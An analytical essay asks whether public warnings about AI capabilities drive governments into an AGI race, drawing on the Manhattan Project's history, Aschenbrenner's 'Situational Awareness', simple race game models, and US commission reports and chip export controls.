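# Do public warnings about AI capabilities push governments to race?

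## The claim and the atomic bomb precedent

A capability warning is a public statement, forecast or test result indicating that artificial intelligence (AI) has, or will soon have, a dangerous or strategically powerful ability. AI researchers, the companies that build AI and official commissions have all issued such warnings. Some add that advanced AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Critics argue that such claims backfire, because a government that hears of something so powerful may want to build it first, and its rivals may then want the same. The result would be a state race, in which two or more governments speed up AI development mainly to get there first. Others reply that governments compete for reasons of their own, and that warnings can also lead to caution and talks.

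Both sides cite the precedent of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. In the popular account, physicists warned a president, he had a bomb built, and the Soviet Union followed. Historians have had eighty years to study the records, so this account can be checked.

### Four links and the evidence for them

Spelled out, the critics' claim is a causal chain:

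1. Someone publishes a capability warning.
2. Officials come to believe that AI brings decisive power.
3. They start or speed up a state effort to get it.
4. A rival government sees this and responds.

The last step is an example of what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

Link 1 is fairly easy to establish because a published warning has a date and an author, but it still takes a briefing, a hearing or a citation to show that the warning reached people with power. Link 2 is harder. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on competition for superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks), argues that a race rests on two assumptions: that the first state to build such a system gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are aware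 of this. Public warnings could contribute to that awareness, but showing that they created it requires memos or testimony in which officials changed their view after encountering the warning and gave it as a reason. The evidence for link 3 is budgets, orders and new offices, plus some reason to think they would not have come anyway. The evidence for link 4 is a rival's decisions that refer to the first state's program. A rival's program does not support link 4 if it was a response to the original warning or was already under way for other reasons.

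A race that follows a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning caused it. A jump in AI capabilities may lead researchers to warn and officials to spend in the same month, with neither group influencing the other. Officials who already want a program may use a warning to justify it. Commercial interest is another possible cause. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes part of the race story to people chasing government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns, and quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on how Washington works: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." People also remember the warnings that preceded a program far better than the ones officials ignored, so the remembered cases are a biased sample.

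The debate also runs together three kinds of statement:

- A test result or forecast of danger describes what a system does or may soon do, and leaves open what anyone should do about it.
- An essay urging a government to win takes such a description as its premise and adds a demand, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in "Situational Awareness" in 2024.
- An official recommendation comes from a body with standing to advise the state, such as the US commission that asked Congress the same year for a "Manhattan Project-like program".

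The distinction matters for the remedy. If an essay would have persuaded officials without a laboratory's test results, withholding the results would have changed nothing. But the laboratory is part of the cause if the essay persuaded officials only because the results backed it. A recommendation shows what the commissioners believed, but it isn't evidence for link 3 until a government adopts it.

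Not every AI race is between governments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Companies compete for customers and capital, and would do so even if no official had ever read a warning. Their spending supports link 3 only where a government funds it or removes obstacles to it in order to beat another government.

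### The letter to Roosevelt

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had first drafted. Einstein wrote that research on nuclear chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs. He also wrote that Germany had stopped the sale of uranium and that German physicists were doing uranium research, according to the summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*. Alexander Sachs read the letter to Roosevelt and added his own comments on the danger of this research in German hands, according to the Library of Congress (2020). All this lobbying was private, and there was no public warning.

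Link 2 held. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), Roosevelt wrote that he had found Einstein's material so important that he had convened a board, with Army and Navy members, to investigate. According to the Energy Department's historians, on the website of its information office OSTI, he acted because he believed that the country could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs.

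Link 3 is much weaker than is popularly believed. The board recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, but the money did not arrive. The historian Lanouette recounts in *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* that Szilard went back to Einstein with a plan to let a journal print Szilard's paper on the subject if the government did not pay. The funds then came. Szilard had used the prospect of publication, and of what Germany might learn from it, to pressure his own government.

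Even then little happened. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes a small exploratory committee and several unproductive years. As late as May 1941, an American review committee was still describing bombs that used slow neutrons, a mistaken idea of how a bomb works. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, had already worked out in a few days in March 1940 that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would make a bomb. Their memorandum led to a British government committee known as MAUD. After American officials saw the British calculations, they scaled the work up and handed it to the Army, and in 1942 it became the Manhattan Project.

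Accounts differ on how much the letter mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls it vital but also lists the MAUD report among the other influences, while Wellerstein attributes the scale-up to the British estimates. The two views are compatible, since the letter may have been necessary but far from sufficient. The letter, which was private, warned about Germany and led to a committee. The factories came more than three years later, after a secret technical estimate that a bomb was feasible.

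### What Germany was doing

*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Manfred Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compared the German uranium project with the resources the Manhattan Project consumed, and concluded that Germany, the feared rival, never started a bomb program. Estimates put Germany's wartime nuclear budget at 10 million marks, while the American project cost 2 billion dollars. The paper finds that a German uranium bomb was out of reach, and that a few plutonium bombs were conceivable only if a crash effort had begun by about mid-1940. At that point Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for such an effort.

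Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, disagrees about the scientists and thinks they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reject this, pointing out that nobody in Germany produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum or did any work on fast neutrons in uranium-235. The dispute matters little for the causal chain, because both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort.

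Publishing an important capability does not always set off a program. In June 1940 the American physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published a paper from which a specialist could infer that a reactor would breed a new bomb material, later named plutonium. German scientists read it, and the introduction to a German army report of February 1942 praised the prospect of such a material. But the report's technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports, contained no work on it. No program followed, although the disclosure had reached the state that the Allies feared.

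The Allies had some published evidence about whether Germany was building a bomb. German journals carried about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read them for the first few years and found them reassuring. The Americans probably never studied them systematically. In March 1944, a revealing German paper reached Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and he cautioned that the ignorance in it might be feigned. His caution was prudent, but almost no evidence from a rival can reassure someone who reasons this way.

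According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the US mission that hunted for German nuclear work, had determined by November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in a reasonable time. The US continued its own project, which Popp and colleagues attribute to momentum, given what the project had already cost, and to the war with Japan. Wellerstein describes a gradual change of purpose, from a deterrent against a German bomb to a weapon that its makers assumed they would use, with the target moving from Germany to Japan. A group of Chicago scientists tried to start a discussion of this change, but those in power never took their proposals seriously. A government can continue a project after the belief that started it has been disproved. If that holds for AI, correcting an exaggerated warning a few years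 later may come too late to matter.

### Flyorov and the empty journals

The McMillan and Abelson paper was the last on fission to appear in the United States during the war. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Red Army lieutenant who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium, came across foreign scientific magazines. According to Scientific Russia, he noticed that articles on nuclear questions had disappeared and that the physicists who used to write them were publishing nothing new. He concluded that the West was working on an atomic weapon and had classified the research, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet work. The encyclopedia article *Georgy Flerov* dates the letter to April 1942 and says he noted a silence in Germany too, which is hard to reconcile with the 500 German papers.

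His inference was right, and it complicates the advice to keep quiet, because scientists who stop publishing also reveal something, at least to a reader who knows what they used to publish. Soviet scientists also made the reverse inference, correctly concluding from a German book on cosmic rays edited by Werner Heisenberg that Germany was not building a bomb.

But the letter did not start the Soviet program by itself. Others had tried before. Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) was a last attempt to win the leadership over to a military nuclear program, despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. The difference by 1942 was intelligence. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet sources reported massive British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941, and the Kremlin began to take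 an interest in its own nuclear scientists. According to the archive summary of a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, Stalin began a small-scale effort in late 1942 or early 1943, prodded by both his scientists and intelligence reports.

The atomic case therefore supports Link 4 well, although Stalin was responding to a program that spies had found, and no public warning played a part. Wellerstein attributes the Axis powers' ignorance of the program largely to their weak intelligence work inside the United States, where they missed several prominent leaks, while Soviet agents got deep into the project. American officials misjudged both Germany and the Soviet Union. They first believed that Germany was well ahead. Later, according to Houghton's dissertation on US nuclear intelligence, they expected no Soviet bomb before 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August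 1949.

### Criteria for a Manhattan Project-like program

Wellerstein observed in 2013 that almost every week somebody called for a new Manhattan Project on cancer, solar power or nutritional supplements, so the name alone is poor evidence that a government has started one. The table lists five features of the original project, with Wellerstein's figures, and what would count as the same feature in an AI program.

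| Criterion | In the Manhattan Project | In an AI program |
|---|---|---|
| State money | About $2 billion, five times an early estimate, with the first funds from the president's discretionary budget | The government pays for most of the work |
| Central direction | The Army ran the project, with about 125,000 workers at the peak and large industrial contractors | One agency sets the plan and commands the contractors |
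| Secrecy | Officials kept Congress out, and most workers did not know the purpose | The government hides the aim, the budget or the results |
| One goal | A usable bomb, with around 80% of spending on the plants that made its material | One technical target, rather than support for AI in general |
| A presumed rival | Germany | Officials justify the effort by another state's progress |

For AI, the single target would most likely be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program can meet some of the criteria and miss others. Secrecy is the hardest criterion to apply here because, as Wellerstein points out, nobody publicly called for an atomic bomb project. Security staff would have silenced anyone who tried.

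### Two critics of the analogy

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), Rebecca Gibbons argued that nuclear weapons have become the dominant analogy for AI and that the comparison is misdirecting policy. She grants that it has some use, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies likewise decide alone whether to release systems that could eventually harm millions. But the harm from AI arises when other people use a released model maliciously, and she cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of such a capability. This difference also affects link 4, because Stalin needed spies to learn what Los Alamos was doing, whereas a foreign government can try a released AI model for itself, with no state program or warning in between.

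In a Financial Times column of 2 October 2026, the economic historian Adam Tooze challenges the Manhattan Project comparison, which the White House had applied to its Genesis Mission, a federal AI initiative. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he wrote the next day that such analogies console because the listener already knows that the story ended well for the West. He finds the political economy different now. The full column, which the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy, while AI grew out of private firms, search engines and advertising algorithms, funded first by technology companies and then by Wall Street. Tooze also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

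If Tooze is right, much of the acceleration can be explained without fear among officials, and a government can take part in a race simply by leaving its companies alone. His argument does not settle what officials believe or why, but it does show a difficulty at link 2 that was absent in the atomic case. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, warned of existential risk, people immediately suspected them of stirring up fear to get rules that would protect their market position. An official who reads a warning from a company with such a large commercial interest has a reason to doubt it that Roosevelt did not have when Einstein warned him.

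## How a warning becomes an argument for racing

An official who believes a warning that machines may soon outthink people could respond by racing, but also by regulating, negotiating or hardening power grids against attack. The warning becomes an argument for racing only when combined with further premises, which Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out at length in "Situational Awareness".

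### The argument in "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in the chapter summaries on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page for a talk, *Situational Awareness* (2024). OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities (GPT-2) to a smart high-schooler's (GPT-4) in four years. Computing power was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms added about as much again. Developers were also turning chatbots into agents that could act on their own. He expected these trends to continue and produce another jump of the same size by 2027.

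*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the essay's second chapter, argues that superintelligence would quickly follow AGI because hundreds of millions of AGIs could do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The chapter calls this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

The military premise comes in a later chapter, *the free world must prevail*. Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War. A US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He reasons that if superintelligence produces a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough. He thinks such a lead would defeat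 even a nuclear deterrent, since better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

A race also needs a rival, and in 2024 China looked well behind. Aschenbrenner argues that it could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese firms could already make AI chips only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the US has in total. American algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger, but he thought security at the AI companies was so poor that China could steal them. He attaches a condition to this argument, "If and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI".

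Aschenbrenner's case for speed depends most on his next premise, that a country needs a large lead to have time for safety. He accepts that people might fail to control superintelligence, and that developers may have to pause at critical moments, perhaps for six months. A country could pause that long and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. He argues that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain little, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain a decisive advantage. He therefore wants the democracies to win first, and to offer China a deal once it is clear that China has lost.

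Aschenbrenner concludes in *IV. The Project* that there will be some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argues that startups cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon. The companies might keep their own staff and work for the Pentagon as Boeing does. Even so, the plan broadly meets the five criteria for a Manhattan Project-like program, because it involves trillions of dollars from Congress, a merged national effort, researchers in a secure location, a single target and a Chinese rival. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but he also makes a recommendation when he writes that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better".

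### Does AGI bring decisive power?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reduce the case for racing to four assumptions:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing, or probably will.

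The assumption about timing has held up well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Expected dates have moved much earlier since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. The paper adds that AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that the feedback loop has arguably begun.

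The claim that a lead in AI would give a state a decisive advantage is harder to defend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 and still have no decisive edge over a rival just behind it. Large leads are also hard to keep, because a rival can steal a model, train its own on the leader's outputs or sabotage a data centre. In 2025, the common estimate put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means keeping out the best-resourced state attackers. Aschenbrenner agrees that models could be stolen and wants to lock down the laboratories for that reason, but there is disagreement over whether anyone can do that in time.

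An intelligence explosion looks like the best answer to the ladder, because it could turn a small lead into a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, take AGI as given and examine how it would change the balance of power. They conclude that building it would not automatically make the US or China dominant. The owner would have to use AGI to do valuable tasks more cheaply than other methods could, and would sometimes fail. They describe five ways in which AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new weapons, loss of control and knock-on effects in politics. AGI might also arrive gradually and without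 being noticed, so that governments could not tell who had won. Despite these doubts, the analysts recommend that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and that it rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing it.

The claim about nuclear weapons is the boldest. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that a deterrent could be protected with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues cite him but are only partly reassured, because a government that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still be quick to fire in a crisis. Dominance might also be economic. RAND researchers use "decisive economic advantage" to mean an early AGI lead that grows into lasting, self-reinforcing dominance.

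Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no AGI race with China in 2025. A year later, CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley.

### Does a lead buy safety?

A lead helps only if the leader is willing to give some of it up by slowing down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely with the level it has reached. Safety tests show when a developer is about to exceed the safe level. These tests do little for a developer that cannot stop, and a government that has justified its program by the need to beat China will find it hard to stop.

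Faster development is itself harmful. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at each level of capability. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would slow that research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this argument for technical work. It does not hold for treaties, laws and institutions, which take time to develop however good the models are.

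Rendall and colleagues find three further assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan: that China will not start a preventive war while the US pulls ahead, that the US will then be able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and that Washington will care about safety once it has won. They write that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether people could control a superintelligence. They add that an American monopoly could also serve a dictator at home.

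The weakest point of Aschenbrenner's plan may be that it works only if the United States stays well ahead of China. He concedes that a neck-and-neck race would leave no margin for safety. But a trillion-dollar American crash program would be hard to hide and would give China a reason to hurry.

### A game for two states

A small game shows how these arguments interact. Two states each choose to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are only illustrative.

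Let p be the probability, in one state's judgment, that its rival will race. Then:

- restraining is worth 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p
- racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p

Racing is the better choice when 3 − 2p is greater than 4 − 4p, which happens when p, the probability that the rival races, is above 50%. A state therefore holds back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and races if it doesn't. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

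Now a warning persuades both states that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate the world, and the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 6. Racing is then worth 6(1 − p) + 1p = 6 − 5p. That beats restraint by 2 − p, which is positive for every possible p, so both states race however likely each thinks the other is to race. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gets 1 when both could have had 4 by holding back.

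Suppose the warning also convinces both states that any race, even by one state alone, lowers everyone's payoff by 3 through loss of control. Racing is then worth 3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p and restraining is worth 4(1 − p) − 3p = 4 − 7p, so the threshold is back at 50%.

| Payoff to one state | Before the warning | Warning about the prize | Warning about the prize and the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
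| It races alone | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Racing pays if | p is above 50% | always | p is above 50% |

The danger affects a government's decision to race only if its rival holds back. If the rival races anyway, everyone suffers the harm whether or not the government holds back.

The danger also has to be large, and both sides have to believe in it. With a cost of 2 or less, racing is never the worse choice. If only one state fears loss of control, the other still sees a prize of 6 and races. The fearful state then races too, because racing gives it −2 and holding back gives it −3. Fear of defeat also pushes states to race. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and expect that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control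 if the alternative were falling behind. If being left behind is worth −3 instead of 0, before counting loss of control, the threshold drops from 50% to 20%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work through a similar series of tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and first lower the payoff for mutual racing, to reflect catastrophic risk. That change alone leaves racing the better choice. The game becomes a trust dilemma only after they make two more changes. They lower the payoff for racing alone, because they doubt that AGI brings dominance, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because cooperation has benefits of its own. With their final numbers, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to race, though they ask readers to trust the order of the payoffs and not the exact figures.

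The game has each state choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Real states watch each other, talk, inspect and change course, so *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the US and China. The simpler game also treats two unequal countries as identical, ignores companies that would race anyway, and allows neither sabotage nor a middle course between racing and holding back. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes one such course, in which the US would build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled attack without trying to win the race or slow it down. If that raised the payoff for being left behind from 0 to 2, restraint would be the better choice in the first and third versions of the game, whatever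 the rival did.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion without invented numbers. They argue that the premises that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, its rivals have a reason to attack before it is finished. Developers who rush to build such a powerful system are more likely to lose control of it. And a government strong enough to dominate every foreign rival could also crush opposition at home, which undercuts the aim of protecting democracy. The argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who accepts nearly all of its premises, but weaker against an official who believes superintelligence would bring dominance and thinks engineers will keep it under control.

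### Does describing a race help to start one?

The game treats p as fixed, but a warning can change it. Before any warning, an American official who thinks there is a 30% chance that China will race should choose restraint, which is worth 2.8, over racing, which is worth 2.4. If an essay raises the official's estimate to 60%, racing becomes the better choice, at 1.8 against 1.6, although the payoffs in the game haven't changed. Once Washington starts racing, officials in Beijing have much better evidence of an American race than any essay could give them.

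Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind, and the commentator Richard Hanania has made the same charge. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

Defenders of the essay can reply that states would have discovered these incentives anyway. Aschenbrenner expects soaring AI revenue, automated programming and giant computing clusters to alert both Washington and Beijing. According to him, officials largely ignored Szilard's warnings until experiments had convinced most scientists. Flyorov inferred the American bomb project from missing journal articles. This reply works well against the charge that an essay could create a race out of nothing, but poorly against the charge that it could start one earlier, because Aschenbrenner wanted the government to move a couple of years sooner.

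Futerman's own case against Aschenbrenner, made soon after the essay appeared, is about framing. It draws on securitization theory, which studies how speakers present an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. The effect depends largely on whose survival is said to be at stake. In a 2023 dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that great powers tend to fail to deal with a threat to humanity when they come to see it as a matter of national survival. They then seek military strength and supremacy, although the common threat calls for mutual restraint.

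Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and six of "humanity". He concluded that the essay was helping to create the world it claimed to describe. He also doubts that Washington could use its lead to improve safety, because officials who had built a program around national survival would first have to stop thinking in terms of survival. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had gone, which suggests that they might not change their thinking.

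Sears's cases do not show whether the framing or the incentive comes first. Ozone depletion offered no government a military advantage, so it was fairly easy to treat as everyone's problem. Atomic bombs did offer one, and states may have used the language of national security for that reason. If AI offers a comparable advantage, officials could adopt that language without reading Aschenbrenner. But Sears also counts nuclear non-proliferation and the control of biological weapons as partial successes, so military value does not rule out restraint.

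Keeping quiet about the danger is also risky, because officials could easily end up in the middle column of the table, aware of the prize and ignorant of the danger. Governments can see the prize for themselves in company revenues and in models that anyone can try, but the danger of losing control is much harder to see. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the risk of AI escaping control. Public warnings move officials out of the middle column only if they believe the warnings and believe that their rivals do too.

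## Whether the warnings moved Washington

Less than six months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to start one. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All twelve members approved the report, but the commission can only advise Congress.

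### What the commission asked for, and why

The commission proposed that Congress pay for broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give the goods they need a "DX Rating". Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders ahead of all others, so an AI company could get chips or electrical equipment before other buyers.

The commission's goal was vague. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who criticised the report on the day it came out, said it was unclear what achieving such a goal would mean.

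Lovely objected mainly to the evidence. In the commission's 793-page report, he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. Yet Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Lovely compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist.

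The commission's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), largely supports him. It describes a big Chinese industrial effort, including an estimated $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 and a plan to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. But it also puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and AI models. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and the commission thought they were unlikely to catch up at scale using the technology they had. The chapter is good evidence that China wanted a strong AI industry, but it does not show a crash program for AGI.

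Lovely also mocked the report for referring to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. One reader answered that people can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, and that China's published plans are weak evidence of what its leaders privately intend. The second point has some merit, because the commission received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex. Its members may therefore have known more than they published.

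But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, has given reasons that did not depend on secret knowledge of a Chinese program. He told Axios (2025) that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. In May 2025, The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying he assumed that, for the Chinese, "their best is behind the curtain". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had by then released a model that was better than many Americans had expected, so he had a point. But his argument has the same weakness as Oppenheimer's doubts about the German paper in 1944, because almost nothing China did could count against it.

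Axios also asked about loss of control. Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said complacency would worry him more than light regulation. Both men had heard the warning about the danger, but they gave it much less weight than the prospect of gaining AGI.

Neither man mentioned Aschenbrenner in the interview. Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which suggests he took the goal from what AI companies said they were building. The commission held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, before the essay appeared, but it kept updating the report until October. The essay could therefore have influenced the recommendation, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

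Congress was in no hurry to act in February 2025. It was busy with a budget bill, and the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials. There is no sign that Congress has since created the program they described. Schriver now chairs the commission, and Kuiken is vice-chair. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI "from Wafer to Weights", meaning from chips to finished models.

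### Seven years of a race story

Americans had been talking about an AI race with China since 2017. Transformer traces that history in a 2026 investigation, which draws on an academic paper that was still forthcoming, so readers could not check the research behind it. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded think tanks that shaped American policy on China and AI. The article criticizes the foundation despite this relationship.

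In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles took this as a challenge, and a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race. The commission's chapter adds that in May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program had beaten China's best Go player, which Chinese commentators have called a "Sputnik moment". The plan came out only two months later, so officials had probably started drafting it before the match. Neither government needed a warning to react, because Google had shown in public what its system could do and the two states already distrusted each other.

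The same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One of the officials later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is the clearest case of commercial lobbying in this history.

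Other companies had more success with the same argument. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both Scale and Palantir won large defence contracts. But companies that sell to the military would have wanted this money anyway, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from these other motives.

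Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and many of its members were industry insiders. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and some of its researchers had left to found Anthropic because the pace alarmed them. But the commission's proposals were meant to help the country compete, and most would also have benefited the industry.

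Safety-minded people had more influence on the next step, the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. The controls came a month before ChatGPT and 20 months before "Situational Awareness", so neither can have caused them. Older rivalry mattered too, since Washington had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chips in 2019.

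Export controls slow a rival down rather than speed up development at home, so strictly speaking they are not racing. But they can still provoke a race. The commission found that the controls, together with China's own wish for more AI, had spurred the Chinese chip industry to develop faster and spend much more. This finding is better evidence for the last link in the chain than anything the commission offered about AGI.

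After ChatGPT came out, Biden's officials became more concerned with AGI itself. Three ideas spread among them and their advisers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Aschenbrenner argued from the same ideas, but he was one of several people promoting them. Schmidt had set up his own think tank, and CSET and RAND also advised on policy. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay proposing that a group of democracies scale up quickly and keep key chips from their rivals, a strategy he credited to a RAND draft. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. This episode supports the critics better than any other, because officials adopted the premises of the warnings and a strategy built on them. However, they had decided on the first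 chip controls before most of this happened.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's main order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the revocation had been right, but the release can hardly have prompted it, since both happened on the same day. Schriver called the timing of the Chinese advance "really quite helpful" to a review of export controls, and expected the controls to become stricter. People used R1 to argue for fewer rules at home and stricter rules on trade, both of which had supporters before it appeared.

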